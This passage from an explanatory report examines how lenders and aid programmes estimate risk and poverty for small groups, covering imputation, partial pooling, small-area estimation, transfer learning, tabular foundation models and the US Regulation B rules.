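Logistic regression shows most clearly why the extra column corrects the risk estimates. Training reaches the best weights when, for every feature x, the sum of (p − y) · x over all loans is zero, where p is the predicted risk and y the label. The constant in the formula acts as a feature that equals 1 for everyone, so the model's predicted defaults must add up to the actual total. A column that equals 1 for members of the small group and 0 for everyone else adds a further condition:

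sum of (p − y) over the small group's loans = 0

In the example, the model must now predict 55 defaults for the small group instead of 100. The researchers used XGBoost, which doesn't meet this condition exactly but can separate the groups wherever that reduces its errors.

The ranking barely changes because AUC compares one defaulter with one repayer, and in about 85% of pairs in the example, both people belong to the same group. Lowering the prediction for a whole group can't change the order of two people within it. The remaining 15% of pairs raise the AUC within the band from 0.500 to only 0.525. Over a full range of scores, the gain would usually be smaller because large score differences already decide most pairs. Blattner and Nelson's finding that separate models for each group left the AUC almost unchanged therefore doesn't rule out errors in the level of predicted risk.

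The column corrects only the group's average. If half of the small group have a default risk of 3% and half have a default risk of 8%, the model will still predict 5.5% for all of them. If the group has only 200 loans, the correction depends on about 11 defaults.

A correction can also work against a disadvantaged group. Coots and colleagues estimate that using the second model on the platform would lower approvals by about three percentage points for Black borrowers and half a point for men. Approvals would rise by about 1.5 points for women and one point for other racial and ethnic groups. Average interest rates would rise by 0.8 points for Black borrowers and 0.3 points for men.

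### What American law allows

No American lender could legally use that second model. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, bars lenders from considering race or sex in any part of a credit decision. Lenders may consider some other kinds of group membership, as the CFPB's *§ 1002.6 Rules concerning evaluation of applications* sets out.

| Column in a scoring model | Does Regulation B allow it? |
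|---|---|
| Race, colour, religion, national origin, sex | No |
| Marital status | No, apart from narrow exceptions |
| Age | Yes, in a statistically sound system that treats applicants aged 62 or over at least as well as younger ones |
| Immigration status | Yes |
| Occupation, or having no credit file | Yes, unless the lender uses it as a deliberate stand-in for a protected trait |

A lender could correct its predictions for street traders but not for women. It may also use one scorecard for applicants in their twenties or younger and another for everyone else, which could help young people with thin files. It can't put race or sex in the model, even if it has collected them to test its own compliance. A lender that finds it overestimates women's risk has to look for a permitted feature that explains the difference, and Coots and colleagues doubt that one is easy to find.

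Regulation B also directly limits the use of averages. A lender must judge income from part-time work, alimony, pensions or public assistance by the applicant's own circumstances, not by statistics about people with that kind of income. It may not use statistics on how likely a category of people is to have children.

The law on disparate impact, or unintended discrimination, changed in 2026. Federal courts had accepted disparate-impact claims under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act since the 1980s, as Kumar and colleagues explain, although the Supreme Court never ruled on the question. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a final rule published in April, provides that the Act does not authorise these claims. The rule took effect on 21 July, according to the law firm Orrick's summary, *CFPB finalizes amendments to Regulation B, eliminating disparate-impact liability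 provisions* (2026). Mortgages are different because the Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate-impact claims.

Coots and colleagues point out that, before the new rule, the audited platform's pricing gaps could count as disparate impact, while adding race and gender to close them would be disparate treatment. The rule removes the first risk for personal loans, at least in the regulator's view, but leaves the second in place. A lender that accidentally overcharges women now has less legal reason to correct the error, and still can't use the simplest correction, which is to add gender.

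The one partial exception was special purpose credit programmes, which let lenders design loans for people who would otherwise be refused or get worse terms. A programme could require its members to share a trait such as race. The 2026 rule adds prohibitions and conditions for programmes run by for-profit lenders. In June the CFPB also withdrew its guidance on how to run these programmes (PYMNTS, *CFPB Revokes Lending Guidance for Disadvantaged Borrowers*, 2026).

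These limits may not last. On 29 October 2026 the National Urban League and an association of Massachusetts community developers sued to overturn the changes, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), a press release from an organisation that represents the plaintiffs. Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* reports that this was the second lawsuit against the rule.

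### Judging people by where they live

A lender or an aid programme that knows little about a person may fall back on what it knows about their neighbourhood. American lenders once marked out areas where they would not lend because people of colour lived there, a practice known as redlining. But averages for places mislead even when nobody intends to discriminate.

Consider two districts of 1,000 borrowers each.

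| District | Traders | Traders' default rate | Others' default rate | District's default rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 4% | 5% | 4.9% |
| B | 500 | 8% | 12% | 10.0% |

Traders default less often than other borrowers in both districts, and across the two together they default at 7.3%, compared with 7.5% for others. But an analyst with only the district totals would see that the district with more traders has twice the default rate. A straight line through the two points would imply a default rate of about 16% for traders and 4% for everyone else. District B has higher default rates for everyone, perhaps because its economy is weaker, and it also has more traders. Inferring something about individuals from a pattern among groups in this way is called the ecological fallacy.

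Even a correct average for an area is weak evidence about any one resident. If 30% of the people in a village are poor and a programme pays everyone there, 70% of the payments go to people who are not poor. If the programme skips a town where 10% are poor, it misses every poor person there. This is partly why paying everyone in Togo's poorest cantons missed about two-thirds of the rural poor.

### Wealth maps and their missing extremes

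Many poor countries rarely survey household wealth, so researchers train models to estimate it from satellite images. *Beyond Point Predictions* (Pettersson, Bailie and colleagues, 2026) used surveys of roughly 70,000 neighbourhoods in 38 African countries. It averaged household scores in each neighbourhood on the International Wealth Index, which runs from 0 for a household that owns none of the listed assets to 100 for one that owns all of them. Its model predicted this average from daytime and night-time images of a square about 6.7 kilometres wide.

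The model explained 75% of the variation in wealth (R² = 0.75), close to the best in the field. Its typical error was still half the standard deviation of wealth, since √(1 − 0.75) = 0.5. For the middle neighbourhood, the range that should contain the true value 90% of the time was 28.7 points wide. Centred on the average score, a range that wide runs from 18 to 47. Households at the bottom of that range have basic floors and few durable goods, while those at the top have televisions and refrigerators.

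Predicted maps also make poor places look richer than they are and rich places look poorer. When the images don't settle how wealthy a place is, the model's safest guess is close to the average of all the places that look like it. If its predictions are right on average at every level and the relationship is roughly a straight line, then

average prediction = overall mean + R² × (true value − overall mean)

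With a mean of about 32 and an R² of 0.75, neighbourhoods with a true score of 10 get an average prediction of about 16, and those with a true score of 80 get about 68. Neighbourhoods on a poverty line of 20 get about 23, which puts them above the line and could exclude them from aid. That fits the errors Pettersson and colleagues measured. Their model misclassified 20% of the neighbourhoods truly below the line as above it, and 13% of those truly above the line as below it.

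A poor neighbourhood surrounded by richer ones is especially hard to identify. *Decision-Centered Evaluation of Machine Learning Poverty Maps* (2026) tested this in Sri Lanka with a model that used phone and satellite data. It ranked small administrative areas by how much their poverty score differed from the average of their eight nearest neighbours. The prediction error was about 0.50 to 0.55 for areas that resembled their neighbours and about 0.80 for those that differed most, although it did not rise steadily in between. The predicted map still looked much like the real one, with the dry northern interior poor and the western coast wealthy, so a map can get the regions right and still miss the places that a programme has most trouble finding by other means.

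Newer models still have this problem. Zheng, Higuera-Mendieta and colleagues (2026), in *A satellite foundation model for improved wealth monitoring*, trained a network on three million pairs of satellite images before showing it any survey data. Across Africa, its predictions had an R² of 0.63 and a squared correlation with true wealth (r²) of 0.68. Unlike r², R² penalises predictions that are too high, too low or too bunched together, so the difference means some of the error lies in the level or spread of the predictions. Shifting or stretching the predictions could correct that part of the error, but it could not recover the variation in wealth that the images don't explain.

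Pettersson and colleagues handle the remaining uncertainty by letting the model leave some neighbourhoods unclassified. They set the cutoffs so that at most 5% of poor neighbourhoods and 5% of the others would be misclassified. The model then classified 69% of neighbourhoods and left 31% for surveyors to visit. In simulations of 17 countries, this delivered more aid to each eligible neighbourhood than surveying every neighbourhood or paying all of them. But the 5% limit is an average. The researchers note that it may not hold within a subgroup, or in a new region unless someone collects fresh survey data there. The limit also applies to whole neighbourhoods, so it doesn't help to find poor families in a prosperous neighbourhood.

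### Filling in blank fields

Many models can't process missing values, so lenders often replace them with the mean or median of the column. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026), for example, fills missing numbers with the median and missing categories with the most common one. It gives a neutral weight to any category that wasn't in the training data, so an applicant with such an occupation counts as average on that feature.

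Filling in missing values with a population average or median makes unusual people look typical. Suppose 500 applicants report a monthly income of $2,000, the median, and 6% default. Another 500 leave the box empty, mostly because their earnings are low or irregular, and 12% default. If the lender writes $2,000 in the empty boxes, the model gets 1,000 identical applicants and predicts a 9% default rate for all of them. Applicants who really earn $2,000 now look riskier than they are, and those who left the box empty look safer. Low earners also have an incentive to leave the box empty, since the model will then treat them as earning $2,000.

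Some blanks have no true value to recover. Someone who has never borrowed has no "largest loan ever repaid", so filling that cell with a median of $3,000 invents a repayment history. Feng, Calmon and Wang (2023), in *Adapting Fairness Interventions to Missing Values*, give a similar example from health surveys, where people who say they were not ill correctly skip the question about how quickly they got care.

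Filling can be less accurate for one group even when blanks occur purely at random within each group. Jeong, Wang and Calmon (2021), in *Fairness without Imputation*, prove that when an analyst fills every blank with the best single value, the difference between two groups in average squared error is

|(p₁ − p₀)(m₁ − m₀)² + (V₀ − V₁)|

where p is each group's share of the blanks, m is its true mean and V is its variance. Suppose the majority earns $2,000 a month on average and the small group $1,200, both with a standard deviation of $500, and the majority accounts for 80% of the blanks. The best single value is $1,840. The typical error is then about $525 for the majority and $812 for the small group. Filling each group's blanks with its own mean would reduce both errors to $500, but Regulation B would probably not allow it if the groups were defined by race or sex.

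### Flags, trees and dropped rows

A lender can flag a missing value instead of guessing it, by adding a column that equals 1 when the value is blank and 0 otherwise. In a logistic regression, filling blanks with zero and adding a flag has the same effect as estimating the fill-in value from the data. If each $1,000 of income adds −0.8 to the log-odds of default and the flag adds −0.88, the model treats a blank as an income of $1,100. In the example with 1,000 applicants, a flag lets the model predict 6% for one half and 12% for the other.

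Tree-based models such as XGBoost can handle missing values without filling them in or flagging them. Whenever a tree splits applicants by income, the training program tries placing those with no recorded income in each branch and keeps the option that gives the smaller error. These applicants can therefore be grouped with low earners in one tree and high earners in another.

Feng and colleagues prove that filling in missing values can cause a loss of accuracy that more training data cannot repair. For some datasets, when the model must also have similar error rates across groups, any method of filling lowers the best achievable accuracy by a fixed amount, which can be almost a third. The loss occurs because a filled cell no longer shows that the value was missing.

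*Imputation for prediction* (Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2024) explains an earlier theoretical result that a flexible model with enough data can predict as well as possible after almost any kind of filling, including with the mean. This is compatible with Feng and colleagues' result because their proof uses a feature with a limited set of values, where the filled value is one that real people also have. If a lender fills blanks with a mean of $1,837.42, which no applicant reported, a flexible model can learn that this exact figure marks a blank. It can't do that with $2,000, which applicants also report, and a logistic regression without a missing-value flag can't do it with either figure.

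In practice, guessing missing values more accurately does little to improve predictions. Le Morvan and Varoquaux deleted 20% or 50% of the values at random from 19 datasets, filled the gaps using four methods of varying sophistication, and trained three kinds of model on the results. More accurate filling improved simple neural networks but hardly helped XGBoost, the strongest model. Adding flags to mark the filled-in values also improved predictions. Because the gaps were random, their locations carried no information about the outcome, so the flags presumably helped by showing the model which values were guesses. These tests measured overall accuracy, not accuracy by group.

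*Deep learning with missing data* (2025) tested a neural network that uses the pattern of missing values as an input. On 100,000 records with missing values in 41 of 304 columns, it clearly beat XGBoost and random forests. But it was predicting people's credit scores, so it could do well by learning how a scoring company treats missing values, without learning whether a person will repay.

Tests by group have had conflicting results on how best to handle blanks. In Feng and colleagues' experiments, adding flags consistently gave a better combination of accuracy and fairness than filling alone, and the advantage was larger when blanks were related to other features. Jeong and colleagues found that trees that handle blanks directly, with a penalty for unequal errors, compared well with fairness methods applied to filled data. By contrast, Bhatti, Sandrock and Nienkemper-Swanepoel (2025), in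 *The influence of missing data mechanisms and simple missing data handling techniques*, found that deleting every row with a blank was fairest on average. They compared deletion with three ways of filling on three datasets, one of them on credit risk, but did not test flags.

Deleting incomplete rows is a poor choice for a lender, whatever its average fairness score. The measures in that study compare how often the model gives each group a favourable prediction, or how often it is right or wrong about them, so a model can score well while predicting badly for everyone. Bhatti and colleagues also note that earlier research found deletion fairer but less accurate than filling in the blanks. A lender that deletes incomplete rows from its training data still has to decide on applicants with blanks, using a model that has learned nothing from people like them. *Fairness and Missing Values* (2019)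 found that rows with blanks behaved very differently from complete ones, and that training on them gave less biased models.

Flagging missing values is the more sensible default for thin credit files, though the evidence includes few lending datasets. The model still relies on an average, because everyone with the same blank gets the same adjustment unless other features separate them. An immigrant who repaid loans abroad for twenty years and a 19-year-old who has never borrowed may both have empty credit files and get the same flag. American lenders also can't flag every blank, because Regulation B forbids them to consider an applicant's refusal to state her race or sex.

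## Borrowing information from larger groups

A population average can be misleading for a small group, but the group's own records are often too few for a reliable estimate. Partial pooling estimates the group's value as a weighted average of its own data and data from a wider population, with more weight on the group's data as they accumulate.

### Forty loans to market porters

A lender has made 40 loans to market porters, and 6 of them ended in default, a rate of 15%. Among all its borrowers the rate is 8%. The 40 loans alone leave a 95% interval from about 4% to 26%. So the lender adds a prior, treating its general experience as if it were 100 earlier loans to porters, 8 of which went bad. The estimate becomes

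(6 + 8) / (40 + 100) = 10%

or, in general,

estimate = (d + m·r) / (n + m)

where the group has d defaults in n loans, r is the population's default rate, and m is the prior's weight, counted in loans. Here the porters' own 15% gets a weight of 40/140 and the population's 8% gets the other 100/140.

The choice of m matters a great deal:

| Prior's weight, in loans | Estimate for porters | Share of the weight on the population |
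|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.0% | 0% |
| 20 | 12.7% | 33% |
| 40 | 11.5% | 50% |
| 100 | 10.0% | 71% |
| 400 | 8.6% | 91% |
| 1,000 | 8.3% | 96% |

A lender with a 12% cutoff for estimated default rates would lend to porters if it set m above 30 and refuse them if it set m below 30. The estimate also depends on which larger group the lender uses. If it pooled the porters with its self-employed borrowers, and those borrowers had a 12% default rate, a prior weighted as 100 loans would put the porters' estimated default rate at 12.9% instead of 10%.

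### When the group really is different

Pooling makes the estimate steadier but pulls it towards the population's rate, which biases it if the porters differ from other borrowers. The next table compares the typical error (root mean square) of the two estimates, using 40 loans and a prior equivalent to 100 loans.

| Porters' true default rate | Typical error, own loans only | Typical error, pooled | Average pooled estimate |
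|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 2.7 points | 3.7 points | 6.6% |
| 8% | 4.3 points | 1.2 points | 8.0% |
| 15% | 5.6 points | 5.3 points | 10.0% |
| 20% | 6.3 points | 8.8 points | 11.4% |

Pooling gives the smaller error if the true rate is between about 4% and 16%. Outside that range, the lender would do better using only the porters' own few loans.

Pooling hurts unusually safe groups most. If the porters' true rate is 3%, the pooled estimate averages more than twice that. Even if all 40 had repaid, the estimate would be 8/140, or 5.7%, so a lender with a 5% cutoff would still refuse them. Data from more loans to porters would eventually correct the estimate, but a lender that refuses them won't collect that data.

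### Letting the data set the weight

A lender with many small groups of borrowers can estimate m instead of guessing it, because the differences between the groups show how far a typical group is from the average. A hierarchical model does this by estimating two levels together. The lower level describes the outcomes within each group, given that group's true default rate, and the upper level describes how the true rates spread around a common mean.

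If the true rates follow a beta distribution (a curve over the values from 0 to 1) with mean r and standard deviation τ, then

m = r(1 − r)/τ² − 1

A prior worth 100 loans therefore implies that groups typically differ from the 8% average by 2.7 percentage points. If they typically differ by 6 points, the prior should be worth only about 19 loans, and the porters' estimate rises to 12.7%.

To estimate τ, the lender has to remove the spread that chance adds to the observed rates. Suppose it has 50 groups with 40 loans each, and their observed default rates have a standard deviation of 5.1 points. Chance alone would produce about 4.3. Variances add, so the true spread is √(5.1² − 4.3²), or about 2.7 points. This estimate is uncertain even with 50 groups. An observed spread one standard error higher would put m at roughly 55 and the porters' estimate at 10.9%, while one standard error lower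 would put them at roughly 290 and 8.8%.

Groups with more data or less noise borrow less, as *Information Borrowing in Regression Models* (2022) explains. The amount of borrowing also varies widely between topics. *Understanding the Impact of Microcredit Expansions* (2015) fits a hierarchical model to seven randomised trials of small loans and measures borrowing with a pooling factor, which is 0% when a site's estimate rests on its own data and 100% when it rests entirely on the shared average. *Bayesian hierarchical analysis of a multifaceted program against extreme poverty* (2021) puts the factor for those microcredit trials at around 50%, but found only 2% to 7% across the sites of the anti-poverty programme it studied. Applying the microcredit figure to that programme would have blurred real differences between its sites.

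Borrowing information usually helps on average. *On Quantification of Borrowing of Information in Hierarchical Bayesian Models* (2025) proves that, with many groups, a hierarchical model does better than one without borrowing when the correlation between the groups' true values exceeds about 1/(number of groups − 1), or 0.02 for 51 groups. But this is an average over all the groups, and the model can still do worse for an unusual one.

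### How the United States estimates poverty in small counties

Government statisticians have the lender's problem whenever a national survey reaches only a few households in a county. Their methods go by the name of small-area estimation, and the best-known is the Fay–Herriot model of 1979, which *The Two Cultures of Prevalence Mapping* (2021) describes. It has two parts:

- survey estimate for area a = true value + sampling error, with variance V_a
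- true value = prediction from other records + area effect, with variance σ²

The prediction comes from a regression on data that exist for every area, such as tax returns. The final estimate for area a is

γ_a × survey estimate + (1 − γ_a) × prediction, where γ_a = σ² / (σ² + V_a)

This is the same weighting used earlier for one applicant's noisy score, with a regression prediction in place of the group mean. For example, a survey might find that 24% of people in a district are poor, with a standard error of 6 points, while the regression predicts 16% and the area effects have a standard deviation of 3 points. Then γ, the weight on the survey figure, is 9/(9 + 36) = 0.2, and the estimate is 17.6%. In a bigger district with the same figures but a standard error of 1 point, γ is 0.9 and the estimate is 23.2%.

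The survey's design gives V_a, but the analyst has to estimate σ². The squared gap between an area's survey estimate and its prediction should average V_a + σ², so if the squared gaps average 45 and the sampling variances average 36, σ² is about 9. Restricted maximum likelihood, a common method, refines this by finding the σ² that makes the observed gaps most probable, after allowing for the regression weights being estimated from the same data. A Bayesian version averages over plausible values of σ². If the gaps are no bigger than sampling error would produce, the simple calculation gives a σ² of zero or less. Taken literally, that would mean ignoring the survey in every area, including areas that really do differ from their predictions.

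The US programme Small Area Income and Poverty Estimates uses this method. According to the Census Bureau's *Estimation Strategy*, one-year survey estimates are available mainly for counties with more than 65,000 people, which make up about 26% of counties but hold roughly 85% of the population. For the rest, the programme relies more heavily on tax returns, counts of people receiving food assistance, and past census data. It models the number of poor people in each county instead of the poverty rate, because the bureau can't gauge how good its county population estimates are. It then scales the county figures so that they add up to the state estimate. If the counties sum to 950,000 poor people and the state estimate is 1,000,000, the programme raises every county's figure by about 5%.

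Errors in the programme's estimates have financial consequences. *On Data Thinning for Model Validation in Small Area Estimation* (2026) reports that these estimates guided more than $14 billion of federal funds in 2013.

A model with a single σ² assumes that all areas are equally likely to be unusual, but they are not. *A two-component normal mixture alternative to the Fay-Herriot model* (2015) lets each US county belong to an ordinary type or to a type with much larger area effects. It estimates that about 7% of counties are of the second type, and for 40 of the 3,141 counties the probability of being that type exceeds 90%. In the district with the 6-point standard error, raising the standard deviation of the area effect from 3 points to 9 would raise γ from 0.2 to 0.69 and the estimate from 17.6% to 21.5%. If the district were of the second type, the ordinary model would considerably understate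 its poverty.

### Checking the estimates against a census

A census can show whether borrowing has moved estimates for small areas in the wrong direction. *Assessing Fit of SAIPE Models to Census and CPS County Child-Poverty Rates* (Slud, 2003) compared the official county model for school-age children with census poverty rates. The model used the latest census as an input, so a fair check has to use a different census for comparison.

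The model's data also had a gap of a kind familiar to lenders. The model used the logarithm of the number of poor children in the sample, and zero has no logarithm, so it dropped every sampled county where the survey found no poor children. If 10% of children were poor in each of a group of counties, and the survey reached five children in each, it would find no poor children in 59% of the counties, and the model would drop them. The survey's poverty rates in the remaining counties would average 24%. These values are missing not at random, because whether a county is dropped depends on the outcome being measured.

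Another exercise concerned people the census had missed. Before the 1990 count, the Census Bureau held a rehearsal in Missouri and used a follow-up survey to work out how much to adjust the count in each area. *Small Area Shrinkage Estimation* (2012) reports that Datta and colleagues fitted an extended Fay–Herriot model to the rehearsal data by two methods and got nearly the same answers. This suggests that the choice of method mattered little, but both answers could still be wrong because they depend on the same model. Often there is no census or second survey to check against, so analysts have to judge the model by the same survey summaries they fitted it to.

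### Transfer learning

Partial pooling borrows an average. Transfer learning borrows a whole prediction rule, which a lender trains on a large source and then adjusts to a small target. The source might be another country, another lender or an older product. The steps are usually these:

1. Train a model on the source, for example 100,000 loans to salaried workers.
2. Match the features, and decide what to do with those that only one dataset has.
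3. Start the target model from the source model's weights instead of from scratch.
4. Adjust those weights on the target's few loans, with some restraint so that they don't simply fit the noise.
5. Compare the result with a model trained on the target alone, using target loans that neither model has seen.

How well this works depends on how the two populations differ. In *Transfer Learning for Loan Recovery Prediction under Distribution Shifts*, Gerling, Peng and colleagues (2026) distinguish covariate shift, where the mix of applicants changes, from conditional shift, where the same features imply a different outcome, and label shift, where the overall distribution of outcomes changes. They trained a network on a large set of defaulted loans and adapted it to a small set of bonds, to predict how much of a debt a lender recovers after default. The adapted network beat the alternatives when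 bond data were limited, and simulations showed the largest gains under covariate and conditional shift. Label shift remained difficult. A lender entering a market with a different default rate faces label shift immediately. For a yes-or-no outcome like default, though, it can correct part of the error by adjusting the model's constant once it has seen some defaults.

### Many proxy labels and a few true ones

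The borrowed data can also measure a proxy outcome. A phone company may know whether 50,000 customers paid their bills, while a lender has seen only 200 of them repay a loan. *Predicting with Proxies* (Bastani, 2018) shows when the phone data can make up for the shortage of loan data.

Her method first fits a model to the proxy outcomes, which gives a set of weights β_proxy. It then fits the true outcomes by choosing the weights β that minimise

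average error on the true outcomes + λ × (|β₁ − β₁,proxy| + … + |β_d − β_d,proxy|)

The second term penalizes every weight that moves away from its proxy value. The method leaves most weights unchanged and adjusts only those that clearly don't fit the true outcomes. If having a second SIM card predicts unpaid phone bills but doesn't predict loan repayment, that weight moves to about zero and the other 29 stay the same.

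This works well only if the weights for the two outcomes differ on few features. A linear model trained on true labels alone needs a number of them that grows, for a given accuracy, with the square of d, the number of features. With plentiful proxy labels, the number of true labels needed grows with the square of s, the number of features whose weights differ, and only with the squared logarithm of d. Bastani proves that two popular shortcuts, averaging the two models and giving the true rows extra weight in a combined dataset, can beat the better of the two separate models by no more than a constant factor.

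The simulations used 1,000 proxy outcomes, 150 true ones and 100 features. When only a few weights differed, the method came close to a benchmark that was given the differences in advance, but when all of them differed, it did only slightly better than the weighted dataset.

Her two tests on real data suggest that the condition can hold in practice. On Expedia, a travel site, customers click on hotels about ten times as often as they book them. Clicks and bookings depended on nearly the same features, except that a high price discouraged booking far more than clicking. With samples of 10,000 impressions (each is one hotel shown to one customer), the method closed half the gap between the best rival and a model trained on more than 2 million. The number of bookings in those samples is unclear because the paper gives contradictory figures for how rare bookings were. In the other test, the method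 used records of 980 patients from larger healthcare providers to help predict diabetes among 301 patients at a smaller one, and it again did clearly best. One feature that often differed was an obesity diagnosis, which 5.6% of patients had in the larger providers' records and 0.9% in the smaller one's. Their body mass index was about the same, but staff at the smaller provider recorded the diagnosis less often.

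Credit data may sometimes meet the condition too, since Blattner and Nelson's separate models for minority and other applicants were so similar. But the analyst can't verify this in advance, and Bastani's method requires setting aside some true outcomes to choose λ. She set aside 30% of hers, which would give a lender with 16 defaults about five to use for choosing λ.

### Tests on credit and payment data

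*TransBoost* (Sun, Lu and colleagues, 2021) was an early application of transfer learning to credit. The researchers trained it on 5,080 medical loans and up to 1,000 car loans from Lending Club, then tested it on 3,000 other car loans. The method gives more weight to medical loans that resemble the car loans. Its AUC was 0.721 with 100 car loans and 0.720 with all 1,000, while the best of eight other transfer methods reached 0.719 with 100. At a default rate of 10%, it would have approved 74.8% of the test borrowers, compared with 70.9% for the runner-up.

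This is weak evidence that transfer helps excluded people. The published comparisons include no model trained on the car loans alone, so they can't show what the medical loans added. Sun and colleagues argue that their method widens access because the people it approves are poorer, but at a 10% default rate those people earned an average of $72,902, compared with $72,986 for the next-best method. All the borrowers had already passed Lending Club's screening.

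*Covariate-Elaborated Robust Partial Information Transfer with Conditional Spike-and-Slab Prior* (2024) also uses Lending Club data, with 3,458 loans for six purposes, from weddings to house moves. Each purpose in turn was the small target group, and borrowing information from the other five made predictions more accurate. Each group had little data of its own, with fewer than 600 loans on average for 190 predictors.

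*Explainable Domain Adaptation Learning Framework for Credit Scoring in Internet Finance* (2025) describes a method for target groups with no repayment labels. It trains a network to predict default on source loans while making it hard for a second network to tell source applicants from target ones. The tests used four public datasets, one of which records card fraud rather than loans. Transfers from the two smaller datasets raised the AUC by an average of 0.03 over an older transfer method, but the results fell slightly short of training directly on labelled target data. Making the two populations look alike also can't reveal whether the same file implies a different risk of default in each.

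The most encouraging recent result on short histories comes from *TRIDENT-Seq* (2026), which predicts risky payments in two businesses, online shopping and small firms. The researchers trained a network on 1,288,542 payment histories from one business, then adapted it to the other with 10% or 25% of the available labels. This beat training from scratch in all four combinations. Small firms' histories averaged 7.8 events, against 29.5 for shoppers. With 10% of the labels, a network first trained on shoppers' histories identified 8.67% of the small firms' risky cases, compared with 6.13% for one first trained on the firms' own histories. With 25% of the labels, training first on the firms' own histories worked better. Rich records from elsewhere can partly make up for thin ones, at least while labels are scarce, though risky payments are not the same as loan defaults.

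Lu, Ji and Zhang (2026) ran a stricter test in *What Transfers from Training-Only Priors?* In one experiment, they trained a "teacher" model on 50,000 Lending Club loans from 2012 to 2014, then used its scores to help train a small model with just 100 labelled loans from 2015, which they tested on loans from 2016 and 2017. They repeated this with two other credit datasets and with data on Polish company bankruptcies. No method was best in every test. Some small models learned to copy the teacher's ranking of borrowers, but their predicted probabilities still contained substantial errors. Training a model only to rank borrowers doesn't determine the overall level of risk it predicts.

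In 50 random draws of 100 companies from the Polish data, the number of bankruptcies ranged from zero to ten, so 100 labels can carry very little information about bankruptcy. When Lu and colleagues added 500 or 2,000 unlabelled companies scored by a teacher model, all eight average AUCs were higher than those of models trained only on the labels. But the gains varied between random splits of the data, and none of their uncertainty intervals lay wholly above zero.

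### When borrowing makes things worse

Transfer can do harm, which researchers call negative transfer. *Deep transfer learning for image classification* (2022) sets out the formal test:

negative transfer gap = target error with the source − target error without it

The same algorithm has to produce both errors, and a positive gap means that using the source data increased the error. In a simple example, the porters' true default rate is 20%, and pooling raises the typical error for this group from 6.3 to 8.8 points.

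Results on the source or the combined data cannot replace this test. *Reweighting for Transfer Classification* (2026) simulates the problem by gradually rotating the source's boundary between two classes away from the target's. The pooled model stayed close to the best achievable accuracy on the combined data but performed worse and worse on the target. Somewhere between 60 and 90 degrees, it became worse there than a model trained without source data. A safer version used held-out target data to decide how much weight to give the source. It gave the source a lot of weight when the boundaries nearly matched, less as they diverged, and eventually ignored it.

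A lender can copy that procedure by trying several source weights, including zero, and keeping the one that best predicts held-back target loans. Lu and colleagues' results show why the lender needs target data to choose. In a follow-up on the Polish companies, using a network pretrained on synthetic tables, nine choices looked like improvements on the source data, but six of them made the target predictions worse.

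Other remedies filter the source data or help choose the source. *Characterizing and Avoiding Negative Transfer* (2018) trains a second network to spot source records unlike anything in the target and gives them less influence. *A Survey on Negative Transfer* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2020) reviews about fifty approaches, including some that estimate how similar two datasets are before any transfer. *Few-shot Cross-country Generalization of Tabular Machine Learning and Foundation Models* (2026) trained models to predict childhood anaemia in one country and tested them in another, for all 240 ordered pairs of 16 countries. Most AUCs fell between 0.55 and 0.72. Good performance when transferring from one country to another did not necessarily mean good performance in the opposite direction, and the choice of countries mattered more than the choice of model. A larger or more familiar source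 market is therefore not necessarily safer for a lender.

These methods all assume that the lender has some repayment data for the smaller group. If nobody in that group has ever had a loan, the lender can only compare the two groups' features, and groups with identical features can still default at different rates.

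## Pretrained models and synthetic records

To transfer a prediction rule, a lender has to find a suitable source of data and train a model on it. With a pretrained model, the lender can skip this step because the developers have already trained the model on artificial tables or text. The lender adds only its own few loans. A lender can also use its loans to generate records of artificial borrowers.

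### How a tabular foundation model works

A tabular foundation model is a neural network that its developers train once on a vast number of tables. It can then make predictions about a new table without further training. The approach began with the TabPFN series, now developed by the company Prior Labs. According to Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3* (2026), the company trains the model only on artificial tables, which it makes roughly like this:

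1. Pick a random number of rows and columns.
2. Draw a random diagram of causes and effects, in which arrows link some variables to others and never form a loop.
3. Give random values to the variables that have no causes, then calculate each remaining variable from its causes, with some noise.
4. Use some of the variables as features and another as the label.

For each table, the training program hides the labels of some rows, and the network predicts them from the other rows. The program then adjusts the network's weights to reduce the prediction errors. Over millions of tables, the network gets better at working out an unfamiliar table's pattern from its labelled rows.

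A lender gives the finished network its 200 loans, with their outcomes, and the features of a new applicant. The weights stay fixed. Researchers call this in-context learning, because the loans serve only as context for the prediction. In TabPFN-3, the last step is a weighted average of the outcomes in the context:

p = α₁y₁ + α₂y₂ + … + αₙyₙ

Here y is 1 for a defaulted loan and 0 for a repaid one, and the α's add up to 1. The network gives a larger α to borrowers who resemble the applicant in the ways that seem to matter in this table. If the α's of the 16 defaulters add up to 0.12, the predicted risk is 12%. The full model averages several such predictions.

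The network learns from the artificial tables how often a pattern in a few rows holds for the rest of a table, which works much like the prior in partial pooling. It can't have learned from them that late payments are a bad sign, because they contain no loans. For example, 6 of the 40 loans to market porters ended in default. In a simplified case, there are only two kinds of artificial table. A group like the porters defaults at 8% in the first kind, the same as everyone else, and at 20% in the second. The porters' record is about twice as probable under the second kind. If both kinds were equally common in training, the best estimate of the next porter's chance of default would be 16%. If only one table in ten were of the second kind, it would be 10%.

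A lender using partial pooling sets the weight of its own prior, but with TabPFN it inherits a prior from the artificial tables the developers chose for training. Baesens, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction*, warn that real borrowers' data may not resemble those tables, which would harm accuracy and calibration.

### The 2026 credit benchmark

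Baesens and colleagues compared 33 methods on 14 loan datasets, which had from 1,000 to 532,428 rows and default rates from 6.7% to 40%. They tuned the conventional methods for each dataset and ran the foundation models without tuning. The foundation model TabPFN-3 had the highest average AUC, 0.764, compared with 0.750 for the best conventional method, a tree-based model called CatBoost. The original TabPFN, also a foundation model, was among the weakest methods.

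The researchers then made the data scarcer, this time without tuning anything. They cut nine of the large datasets to as few as 100 rows and, separately, removed defaulters from six datasets until the default rate fell from 15% to 0.25%.

| Average AUC | TabPFN-3 | CatBoost | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 750 rows | 0.700 | 0.677 | 0.673 |
| 30,000 rows | 0.763 | 0.754 | Not given |
| 15% default rate | 0.783 | 0.770 | 0.716 |
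| 0.25% default rate | 0.718 | 0.683 | 0.689 |

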